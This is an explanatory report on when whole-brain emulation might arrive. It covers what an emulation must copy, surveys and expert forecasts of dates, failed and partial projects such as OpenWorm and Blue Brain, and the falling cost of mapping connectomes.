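# When whole-brain emulation could arrive, and how much time regulators would have

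## What a whole-brain emulation is and what it has to copy

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by running the same internal process that produces it in the brain. Nobody has built one of a human or a mouse. Science fiction has long called the idea "uploading". Technical discussion still largely follows the terms set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which came out of an Oxford workshop with neuroscientists, brain-scanning specialists and computer scientists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole-brain emulation.

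A whole-brain emulation has to copy a network of cells called neurons. A neuron collects signals from other neurons and, in most animals, fires a brief electrical pulse (a spike) when enough signals arrive. It affects other neurons at junctions called synapses, and may have thousands of them. Synapses differ in strength, and they strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish as an animal learns, which neuroscientists call plasticity. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses between them.

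### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a modern laptop run software written for an obsolete machine by reproducing that machine's processor and memory step by step. It leaves out the voltages in the old chips because nothing the software does depends on them. Sandberg and Bostrom applied this idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of detail.

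They also give a strict version. The state of the brain at time t is x(t). A rule f takes the present state and the inputs I and gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F and f are the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model does not count as an emulation if its outputs match only because someone found a convenient G, while the underlying process is unrelated to the brain's.

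If this definition is taken literally, no model of a brain could meet it. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that real brains work despite being noisy, so if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its behavior is in practice indistinguishable from one of the ways the brain might have behaved. An emulation of a particular woman would therefore say things she might well have said, even though it couldn't predict what she will say next Tuesday.

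Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory itself, if there was one, and could otherwise report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. Good performance on familiar material is therefore weak evidence that a model is an emulation. A tester has to try situations far from the training data or examine how the model works internally.

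According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builder of an emulation needs an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The large-scale behaviour should follow from these, so nobody has to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. They concede that some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect. Emulation can look like an engineering project, with a price and a schedule, largely because it doesn't require the full understanding that neuroscience as a whole is after.

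The phrase "suitable level of detail" assumes that such a level exists. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. It requires some level between atoms and the whole brain at which a model can replace the finer workings with a simple summary. A laser has this property, since a physicist can predict the light without following each atom, but a turbulent fluid does not. If brains turned out to resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

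At the 2007 workshop, participants took an informal poll on where the cut-off might lie, using a scale of eleven levels, from abstract information processing down to quantum effects. Most chose levels four to six. Level four models networks of spiking neurons, level five adds the electrical properties of cell membranes, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells. Two participants thought the first emulations might have to model the states of individual protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of biological detail as a central open question, so every forecast of when emulation will arrive includes a guess about it.

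### The minimum that counts

To make the definition usable, Zanichelli and colleagues introduced the term "minimal brain emulation", for the least a model must have before it counts as an emulation at all. The website that accompanies their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, boils this down to five conditions:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
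- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- It treats each neuron at least as a "point neuron", a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold, with no account of the cell's shape.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, which means thousandths of a second.

The thresholds for calling something a "whole brain" are conventions. The report uses 90% of the neurons, while the website uses 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume.

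Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting all five conditions makes a model a candidate but has no bearing on whether it is faithful. Researchers have to measure faithfulness separately, by comparing the model's predictions with a living brain. An announcement that somebody has emulated an animal could therefore be true by this definition even if the model behaves very little like the animal.

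A model can have as many neurons as a human brain and still not be an emulation. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the full human number, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed. The team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, far too coarse to show a single cell, and had cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. The model meets the condition on neuron numbers but not the one on wiring, so it is a simulation.

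In his own essay, Schons, who led the 2025 report, would require plasticity, some cells other than neurons, and modulatory systems such as hormones, in addition to the five conditions. He knew of no existing model that had all of these. Plasticity is the most important addition, because a model with frozen synapses could meet the five conditions but never form a lasting memory. A human emulation with that limitation would be of little use for most of the work people imagine giving it.

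### Recording, mapping and building

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, making an emulation takes three abilities. One is functional recording, or measuring which neurons are active in a living animal, and when. Researchers do this with fine electrodes, or by engineering neurons to glow under a microscope when they fire. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the model's parameters and hold back others to test it.

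Mapping a connectome destroys the brain. In the standard method, technicians chemically fix the dead brain, remove it, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes image the sections, software traces each neuron from image to image, and people proofread the tracing to correct mistakes. Researchers who want both the brain activity and the connectome of one animal must therefore finish recording before mapping starts. A human connectome would have to come from someone who had died. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that scanning a living brain without harming it would be much harder than slicing, which had already been demonstrated on a small scale.

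The remaining ability is building and running the model. This includes translation, in which modellers turn a static scan into a working model by setting how each neuron and synapse behaves. It also includes giving the model a simulated or robotic body, since a brain without senses or muscles has nothing to respond to and no way to act.

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work differently in 2008, into scanning, translation and simulation, with no separate category for recording from living brains. They hoped modellers could deduce what each neuron does from a good enough scan, but they listed this among the plan's main uncertainties. The 2025 report treats recording as an equal part of the work, but recording does not scale well. No team has recorded 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. The best attempts have captured about half of the neurons in a worm, about 80% of the brain in a larval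 zebrafish, and roughly one million of the 70 million neurons in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Emulating a human brain would therefore still depend heavily on inferring function from structure, as Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to do in 2008.

### How large the job is

The four animals in the table are the usual steps toward emulating a human brain. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

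| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume | Connectome today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | Yes, about ten; the first dates from 1986 |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ | Yes, for both sexes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | no full count; about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ | No; largest dense piece is 1 mm³ of cortex |
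| Human | about 86 billion | no full count | 1–1.5 million mm³ | No; largest piece is about 1 mm³ of cortex |

The newest connectome is that of the male fruit fly. It has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a September 2026 announcement by UKRI, the British public research funder. These totals exceed those in the table at least partly because the map includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe it as the largest brain map to date. They work at Google Research, which helped make it.

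The largest complete map, of a fly's brain and nerve cord, covers about 1/400th as many neurons as a mouse brain has and about 1/500,000th as many as a human brain has. The gap is even larger by volume, which is probably a better guide to the work of imaging because microscopes have to cover all the tissue. A human brain has some 20 to 30 million times the volume of the fly's brain and nerve cord. Researchers have imaged only one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the necessary resolution, which is 0.00007% of the brain. Most of the work on that sample is unfinished, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells.

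### A typical brain or a particular person

People who give dates for human emulation do not always mean the same achievement. The biggest difference is whether the emulation has to reproduce a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's list of success levels includes both cases. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of its species, including the capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. The owner of an emulated pet, for example, should be able to recognise it. Higher levels cover emulations that could take over a person's job or social role, that have conscious experience, or that count as the same person living on. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set these aside because they considered them poorly understood and hard to test.

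Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. No single animal is likely to supply enough data, so modellers will pool measurements from many, and the resulting model will not have any individual's memories. He says his estimates, for both small animals and humans, do not cover copying a particular individual.

Pooling has a precedent in the worm connectome of 1986, which combined data from several animals, including a larva and a male, and served as the standard reference for decades. Worms are unusually uniform, yet Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. It is unclear how much such differences matter to a running model. In a species with more variable brains, an average of many wiring diagrams might not describe a working brain. Sandberg and Bostrom were also wary of pooling because,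 they wrote, a model of an organism built from general data about its species, rather than from any individual, would not be a true emulation.

The two aims also require different brain maps. Copying one person requires that person's brain, well preserved and mapped with few gaps, because the copy would lack anything the map left out. The builders of a generic emulation can fill a gap in one brain with data from another. A generic human emulation should therefore come first, perhaps by a wide margin, and it would already have the human capacity to learn. When a forecast gives a late date, it may be for personal copies rather than generic emulations.

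It is still unclear whether a working emulation requires a wiring map first. The minimal criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues include an accurate connectome, and Schons writes that emulation without a wiring map would be impossible. But a definition cannot settle what is technically possible. In the 2008 sense, a model qualifies if it runs the same causal process as the brain, however its makers found out what that process is, and they might conceivably do so from recordings and partial maps. If the map does have to come first, the arrival of emulation depends partly on how fast people can make it.

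## The view that human emulation is a century away

Some neuroscientists think most of the work of emulating a human brain would remain after its wiring was mapped. Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects that people will one day upload a mind into a computer, and he thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades. But in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025), he writes, "I would be shocked if mind uploading works in the next 100 years," and adds that it might happen in 200.

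Most of Rahnev's reasons concern the work that remains after a brain's connections have been mapped. Each neuron constantly adjusts how it works, so a model has to include those adjustments as well as the connections, and nobody knows how much detail it needs. If scientists understood how brains compute, they could copy only the essential parts, but Rahnev thinks they are very far from that understanding. Another route would be to replace a living brain's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, but nobody can yet replace even one.

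Rahnev's standard for an upload is also stricter than the minimal criteria. He wants the person's memories and awareness to survive, with simulated senses accurate enough not to harm their mental health. He gives no date for a generic emulation, which would need less.

### What 312 neuroscientists answered

Survey evidence supports the century figure. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. One group of invitees consisted mainly of researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in a brain, and 33 of the 273 people reached responded (12.1%). The other group came from the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 responded (7.3%). Respondents received $75 or $20 for finishing.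 Only 230 answered every mandatory question, and the questions about emulation came near the end.

The survey defined a whole-brain emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour "would be indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". That describes a copy of one individual, not a generic emulation. Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The medians were:

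| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years, which jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, 2200 and "Never". A median of 2125 could therefore represent any year from about 2110 to 2137. The table shows how unsure a typical respondent was, but not how much respondents disagreed with one another. Only 10.3% saw less than a 10% chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain. For regulators, the 10% column matters at least as much as the median, and its date for human emulation is 2075, fifty years earlier.

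In the survey, which was mostly about memory, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than in molecular details. That seems to favour emulation from a connectome, a map of synaptic connections. But a majority also thought that recovering a memory from a preserved brain would, in at least some cases, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules, which existing connectomes do not record. No one has yet shown that a memory can be recovered from a preserved brain. The podcast Brain Inspired describes a $100,000 prize for reading one non-trivial memory from a connectome, and according to Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), nobody had won it by December 2025.

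The survey also asked for three probabilities, all about what would be possible in theory:

- The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a brain preserved under ideal conditions would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Opinion split into two camps, one near 75% and the other near 10%.
- The median was 40% for an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memory behaviour, if modellers had a detailed map of its brain but activity recordings only from other members of its species.
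- It rose to 62% if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells, and if the map was fine enough to capture whatever detail matters.

Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* omitted the condition attached to the 40% and reported it as the chance that anyone will one day emulate a human brain. That condition is the more realistic one for people, because nobody can record from most of a living person's neurons.

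### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

Sceptics often point to the worm *C. elegans*. Its connectome was published in 1986, after a 15-year project, but forty years later there is still no convincing digital worm. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) sets out the critics' objection that if people cannot emulate 300 neurons with the wiring diagram, they have little hope of emulating anything bigger. Schons calls the present collection of digital animals "the world's most disappointing zoo", but he is more hopeful than the critics.

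OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, combined the worm's wiring with models of ion channels (the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents) and a simulated body. The simulated worm can crawl in a basic way, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body, so it gets no feedback from its own movements. Researchers have measured few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers had to infer many values from other species.

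BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, added the missing feedback. Its simulated body has 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards the source of a chemical much as a real worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a significant advance, though it covers only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and one kind of behaviour. The researchers checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. They set the synapses' properties by searching for values that reproduced recorded brain activity. Such a search can settle on wrong values, because many combinations may fit the same recordings.

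In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, Davy Deng concludes from this history that modellers cannot simulate a brain from its wiring alone. Deng, a doctoral student who works on worm emulation at the institute, wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

Defenders of emulation reply that the worm modellers never had enough data on what the neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the technique of switching a worm's neurons on and off with light dates only from 2005, and that large-scale recording is still immature. One of the best datasets covers about 60 freely moving worms, with roughly 150 neurons recorded in each, half the total, in 16-minute sessions at fewer than two images per second. In 2024 another team pooled recordings from 284 worms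 and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated that they would need some 8,400 worms to predict about two minutes.

More data on the worm is probably within reach. In 2023, researchers proposed measuring how each of its neurons responds to inputs. They expect the experiments to take thousands of hours but have not published a budget. In the magazine Asterisk, an advocate of worm simulation concedes that more than 25 years of attempts have had little success, but argues that today's technology makes simulating the worm possible. If that is right, the work has failed so far partly because it was neglected, and not only because it is difficult.

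The reply is a good one, but it has limits. Steven Flavell's team recorded more than 150 neurons at once, and he said these were almost all the neurons in the worm's head, Scientific American reported. So modellers already have something close to a recording of the worm's brain, though it is slow and brief. The reply also doesn't apply to people, because whole-brain recordings of humans are out of reach. If a faithful worm emulation turns out to need such recordings, human emulation will have to wait until someone can work out what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. The worm is a good place to learn how to do this, though an imperfect one because many of its neurons use graded signals instead of spikes.

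### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The other common example is the Blue Brain Project, led by Henry Markram, which set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. The Human Brain Project later took up related goals. It launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over a decade and Markram as a co-director. Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain* explained at the time that researchers planned to build an artificial brain that behaved like a real one, then take it apart to see how it worked.

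Neither project produced a whole-brain emulation. Blue Brain published models of parts of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, or 2% of the about 210 million that a rat has by Schons's figures. He credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

Blue Brain's outcome is weaker evidence for a century's wait than the worm is. Its modellers had to make assumptions about how the neurons connect because they had no rodent connectome, and there still isn't one. The outcome is a good reason to distrust the goals that large projects announce at launch, but it is less informative about what modellers could do with a complete map.

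### What other researchers say

Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute in Seattle belongs to the team that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Speaking about mapping in April 2025, he told The New York Times (2025) that the human brain "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible" and that "We are not going there anytime soon." He is optimistic about mapping the mouse brain. His group had recently worked out how to cut an entire mouse brain into microscopically thin sections.

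His employer, the Allen Institute, has since been more hopeful, announcing in May 2026 that scientists now see human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. One of its researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-authored the 2025 report on the field. Collman's remark is consistent with that estimate, since few people would call several decades "anytime soon", but it doesn't support a date of 2125.

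The McGovern Institute asked Deng and five colleagues about moving human consciousness into a machine. None of the six gave a date, and they do not agree with one another:

- Alan Jasanoff, a professor, finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge, but adds "never say never".
- Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says scientists lack even a list of the human brain's circuits and have no agreed standard for a good enough model.
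- Ila Fiete, also a professor, thinks the transfer could be possible. She sees promise in early work that infers what individual neurons do from connectomes and machine learning, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole brain.
- Catherine Liang, a doctoral student, thinks whole-brain emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised.
- Caitlin Lienkaemper, a postdoctoral fellow, is sceptical partly because scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness.

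Jasanoff's and Lienkaemper's doubts are largely about consciousness, which have little bearing on when a working emulation will arrive. Regulators could face one long before anyone settles whether it is conscious. Brown's and Deng's doubts matter more for timing because they concern what a model must contain to work.

### How far to trust the date

Experts do not always forecast their own field's technology well. In 1979 the Nobel laureate Francis Crick dismissed the idea of understanding the anatomy and activity of a cubic millimetre of brain, writing, "It is no use asking for the impossible." Collman's team recorded and mapped a piece that size 46 years later. Crick's mistake is a reason to be wary of pessimism about collecting data, but it bears less on Rahnev's worry, which is about turning the data into a working model.

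Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looks back at a 2014 collection of essays, many of them by people planning or running the big neuroscience projects of the time. He concludes that "We are very bad at predicting exponential technology" and that developing treatments from neuroscience is still hard. Enthusiasts make mistakes too, as Blue Brain showed, so the record does not justify simply making every expert's date earlier.

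The survey answers suggest that respondents had not thought very hard about the dates. At least half said they were 90% confident that someone would have emulated a human by 2200. Yet the median estimate of the chance that emulation was possible even in theory, given a full map and recordings from the same brain, was only 62%. The respondents who were confident about the date may not have been the ones who doubted that emulation was possible, or some may have had a different method in mind. Many may also have answered inconsistently, rating emulation as more likely to happen than to be possible. In written comments, some described their answers on memory as "wild speculation".

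The authors' affiliations are a further concern. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose in the preprint that CryoDAO, a research association for cryopreservation, funded the work. McKenzie works for a brain-preservation organisation, and Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death and sits on CryoDAO's board. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that people should abolish death. Authors with these interests might like neuroscientists to say that preserved brains keep their memories, so the 40% and 41% figures deserve more caution than the dates. They have no obvious reason to want a date as late as 2125, and a preserved brain could be stored until then anyway.

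To limit bias, the authors told invitees only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that emulation enthusiasts were overrepresented. They have also made the responses public. But more than nine in ten of the people contacted did not take part, so the sample could still be unrepresentative in other ways.

The biggest uncertainty is what respondents assumed about the future. The published question about dates mentions neither funding nor AI. Someone who assumed that budgets would stay about the same would sensibly give a later year than someone who expected a crash programme or a steep fall in the cost of mapping. Someone who expected AI to take over most research might give a much earlier one. Some respondents may have allowed for these possibilities. They left hundreds of written comments that might show what they assumed, but the comments had not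 been analysed when the results were published.

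## The view that human emulation is decades away and depends on money

The neuroscientists' survey did not tell respondents what budget to assume, whereas budgets are central to Schons's 2026 forecast. He estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and could arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions and could arrive by the late 2040s. Both estimates assume that researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, most likely a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly. He thinks this first step could take three to eight years and cost about $100 million.

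| Emulation | Cost | Date | If his error bars apply in full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly or larval zebrafish | about $100 million | 2029–2034 | none given |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | $10 billion, 2040s |
| Human | tens of billions | late 2040s | hundreds of billions, late 2060s to late 2090s |

Schons describes the mouse and human figures as optimistic, so the late 2040s is the early end of his range. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, a mouse emulation could take ten more years, and a human emulation could take 20 to 50 more. The neuroscientists' median dates, 2075 for a 10% chance and 2125 for a 50% chance, were for a copy of one individual, while Schons forecasts a generic emulation. The two views are therefore closer than "late 2040s" and "2125" make them seem.

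He drew on about 3,500 hours of research with his colleagues and on discussions with more than 50 researchers, but his dates are still judgements, and he publishes no model that produces them. In 2023 he thought the idea absurd, because a new report put the cost of mapping a single mouse brain in the billions. Three new mapping methods changed his mind. His forecast therefore depends on the cost of mapping a brain, which is also the part outsiders can most easily check.

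The $100 million for a small animal would pay to industrialise work that laboratories now do piecemeal. Staff would record the brain activity of several adult insects or young fish and then map the same animals' brains. A collaboration between Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia has been doing this with a zebrafish larva since 2019, at a cost of more than $10 million. Schons expects later datasets to be much cheaper. Modellers could use several such datasets to test which biological details make a model more accurate before anyone committed $1 billion to a mouse.

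### How a dead brain becomes a connectome

The male fruit fly connectome of September 2026 is a good example of how mapping works, because its makers published figures for nearly every step. The final paper appeared in *Cell*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint, also describes the work.

Mapping starts with chemical fixation, which must happen before the tissue decays. With laboratory animals, technicians can pump the fixative through the blood vessels under terminal anaesthesia, so decay hardly begins, but human brains usually reach a laboratory some time after death.

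The next step is slicing. If a section tears or goes missing, the software can no longer trace the neurons that passed through it. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* that missing sections forced the team that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex to divide the sample and reconstruct the parts separately.

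For the fly, seven electron microscopes then spent 13 months imaging 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue. The images contained 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side. Software aligned the images and worked out which voxels belonged to the same cell. It also looked for synapses, finding 46 million sites that send signals and 312 million that receive them. About 18% of its detections were wrong, and it missed about 19% of the real synapses.

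Proofreaders look for the two kinds of mistake that tracing software makes. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, and a merge joins two separate neurons. Berg and colleagues put the proofreading at 44 person-years for 166,691 neurons, or about half an hour per neuron if a working year has 2,000 hours. Schons gives a similar figure of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

Even a finished connectome has gaps. Berg and colleagues report that only 40.1% of the detected connections, about 125 million of 312 million, have a proofread neuron at both ends. The total of 124 million in UKRI's announcement probably comes from this count. Most of the other connections have at least one end on a small fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. The team proofread every fragment with more than 100 connections, so few whole neurons can be missing, and the map is at least roughly as complete as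 earlier ones. Nobody knows how much the loose fragments would matter to an emulation.

MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project, reports in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* that the map is the first to join a fly's brain and nerve cord through an intact neck. This is especially useful to modellers because it lets them follow a signal from the eyes to the legs, which they must do to build a model that can control a body.

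### Why a mouse map looked unaffordable in 2023

The report that discouraged Schons came from Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. By his account, it estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, the images would fill about 500 petabytes, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Wellcome's own summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. It recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

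Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts the same report and adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons, bringing the total to between $8 billion and $22 billion. Payne says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, but on these figures the share is 86 to 95%.

Mouse neurons take so long to proofread because they are large and heavily branched. Schons reports that one can take 40 hours or more. Park and colleagues report that people made more than a million edits to proofread about 1,500 cells in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or nearly 700 per cell.

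The 2023 estimate may even have been too low. It allows 100,000 person-years for 70 million neurons, or about three hours each, far less than 40. Schons also gives a current price of about $1,000 per rodent neuron for proofreading alone. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, more than three times the upper estimate he quotes from 2023. Some of the difference may come from how thoroughly each neuron is assumed to be checked, but paying people to proofread a whole mouse brain would be impractical under either estimate.

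### Making the tissue bigger

Light microscopes cannot normally distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart. Many brain structures are ten to twenty times smaller than that, so connectomics depended on electron microscopes for decades. Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak the tissue in the ingredients of a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. Once the gel has set, they loosen the tissue with heat and detergent, then add water. The gel swells and moves the proteins apart while keeping their arrangement much the same.

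Repeated swelling can enlarge tissue about twentyfold, according to Schons. If the tissue expands that much in every direction, its volume grows about 8,000 times. A whole human brain would swell to nearly ten cubic metres, so technicians would have to work on it in pieces and would still have a large volume to image.

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) presents LICONN, a form of light microscopy fine enough for connectomics. According to preLights' commentary on the preprint, *Light microscopy based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, the researchers expand the tissue in a gel and stain it according to how densely proteins are packed, which makes cell outlines visible. Deep-learning software then traces the neurons. The team reconstructed samples of mammalian brain tissue down to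 individual synapses without an electron microscope.

LICONN has another advantage over electron microscopy, whose images contain little information about molecules. In expanded tissue, researchers can add fluorescent labels for particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, and see them in the same sample as the wiring. That would help with translation, since a model has to include how each synapse behaves. It also partly addresses the concern of neuroscientists who thought that recovering memories would require measuring individual biomolecules. But LICONN was tested on small samples, and it could still fail on a whole brain if the tissue tears or swells unevenly.

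### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation in California, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart with a method called PRISM. Park and colleagues, most of whom work there, injected the hippocampus of mice with a mixture of viruses that carried genes for 18 protein tags. Each infected neuron received a random set of tags, about four on average, and the tagged proteins spread along its branches. Eighteen tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 combinations, so two neighbouring neurons will rarely have the same one.

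At least three weeks later, the researchers killed the mice, cut the brains into slices and expanded the tissue fivefold. A light microscope can distinguish only a few colours at once, so they stained a few tags with antibodies, photographed them, stripped the antibodies off and started again with others. They needed 12 rounds of imaging to cover the 18 tags and five markers for synapses.

The sample measured about 10 million cubic microns, or 0.01 cubic millimetres. It contained 298 cell bodies, and 146 of them carried at least one tag. About 80% of the tagged cells had a combination of tags that was unique within the sample. With the barcodes as well as the shapes of the neurons, the software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making a mistake. In one comparison, adding barcodes to the tracing step cut the corrections needed from 1,466 to 690. The barcodes also let the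 software reconnect neurons across small gaps in the tissue, and in simulations it crossed gaps of up to hundreds of microns. This could make missing sections far less damaging.

The eightfold gain is relative to the same tissue seen in a single colour, not to the best electron microscopy. Half the cells in the sample had no tags, and Park and colleagues still regard dense mapping, which traces every neuron, as future work. They suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in a mouse brain its own barcode. That would allow about a billion combinations for some 70 million neurons, but the viruses would also have to reach all of them.

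Applying the method to people would be harder, because someone has to inject the viruses into a living brain weeks before death, which is routine in mice but would be an extraordinary request to make of a human donor. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, announced that other laboratories could have the constructs, methods and data, so independent tests in animals should be possible.

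### Letting software do the proofreading

Google's PATHFINDER is designed to avoid mistakes without changing the tissue. It divides the images into fragments of neurons, proposes ways of joining them, and rejects joins that don't look like real neurons, as a human proofreader would. Schons explains that its makers trained the network that checks the joins on thousands of neurons that people had already verified.

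In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on all the axons, the long output fibres of neurons, in a volume of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. They calculate that proofreading could be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain assumed. They measured the error rate but partly extrapolated the speedup, and axons from one region of cortex may not be representative of the rest of the brain. For human tissue, PATHFINDER has a clear advantage over barcodes because it needs only images.

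*Autoproof* (2025) provides similar evidence from the male fly connectome. It describes software that learned from corrections people had already made to that dataset. The software could have delivered 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80% lower cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. But the first map of a new species or kind of tissue would still need a good deal of human correction to provide training examples.

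### What the $100 million covers

Schons's $1 billion is the price of emulating a mouse, which requires recordings, modelling and testing as well as a map of the brain. His prices for the map alone are lower. At the start of his essay, he writes that the three methods have opened a path to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million. Later he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions and each further one in the tens of millions, assuming that software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

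He doesn't give a source for the $100 million, but it closely resembles a prediction Payne made for E11 Bio in December 2024. Payne expected a mouse connectome within five years and a cost reduction of at least a hundredfold. A hundredth of $8–22 billion is $80–220 million, so "$100 million" and "low hundreds of millions" could both describe the same estimate.

Payne's expected savings can be applied to each stage in turn:

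| Stage | Cost with 2023 methods | Expected saving | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaging | $200–300 million | tenfold | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | about $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | nearly all of it | under $75 million, if the total is to be $100 million |

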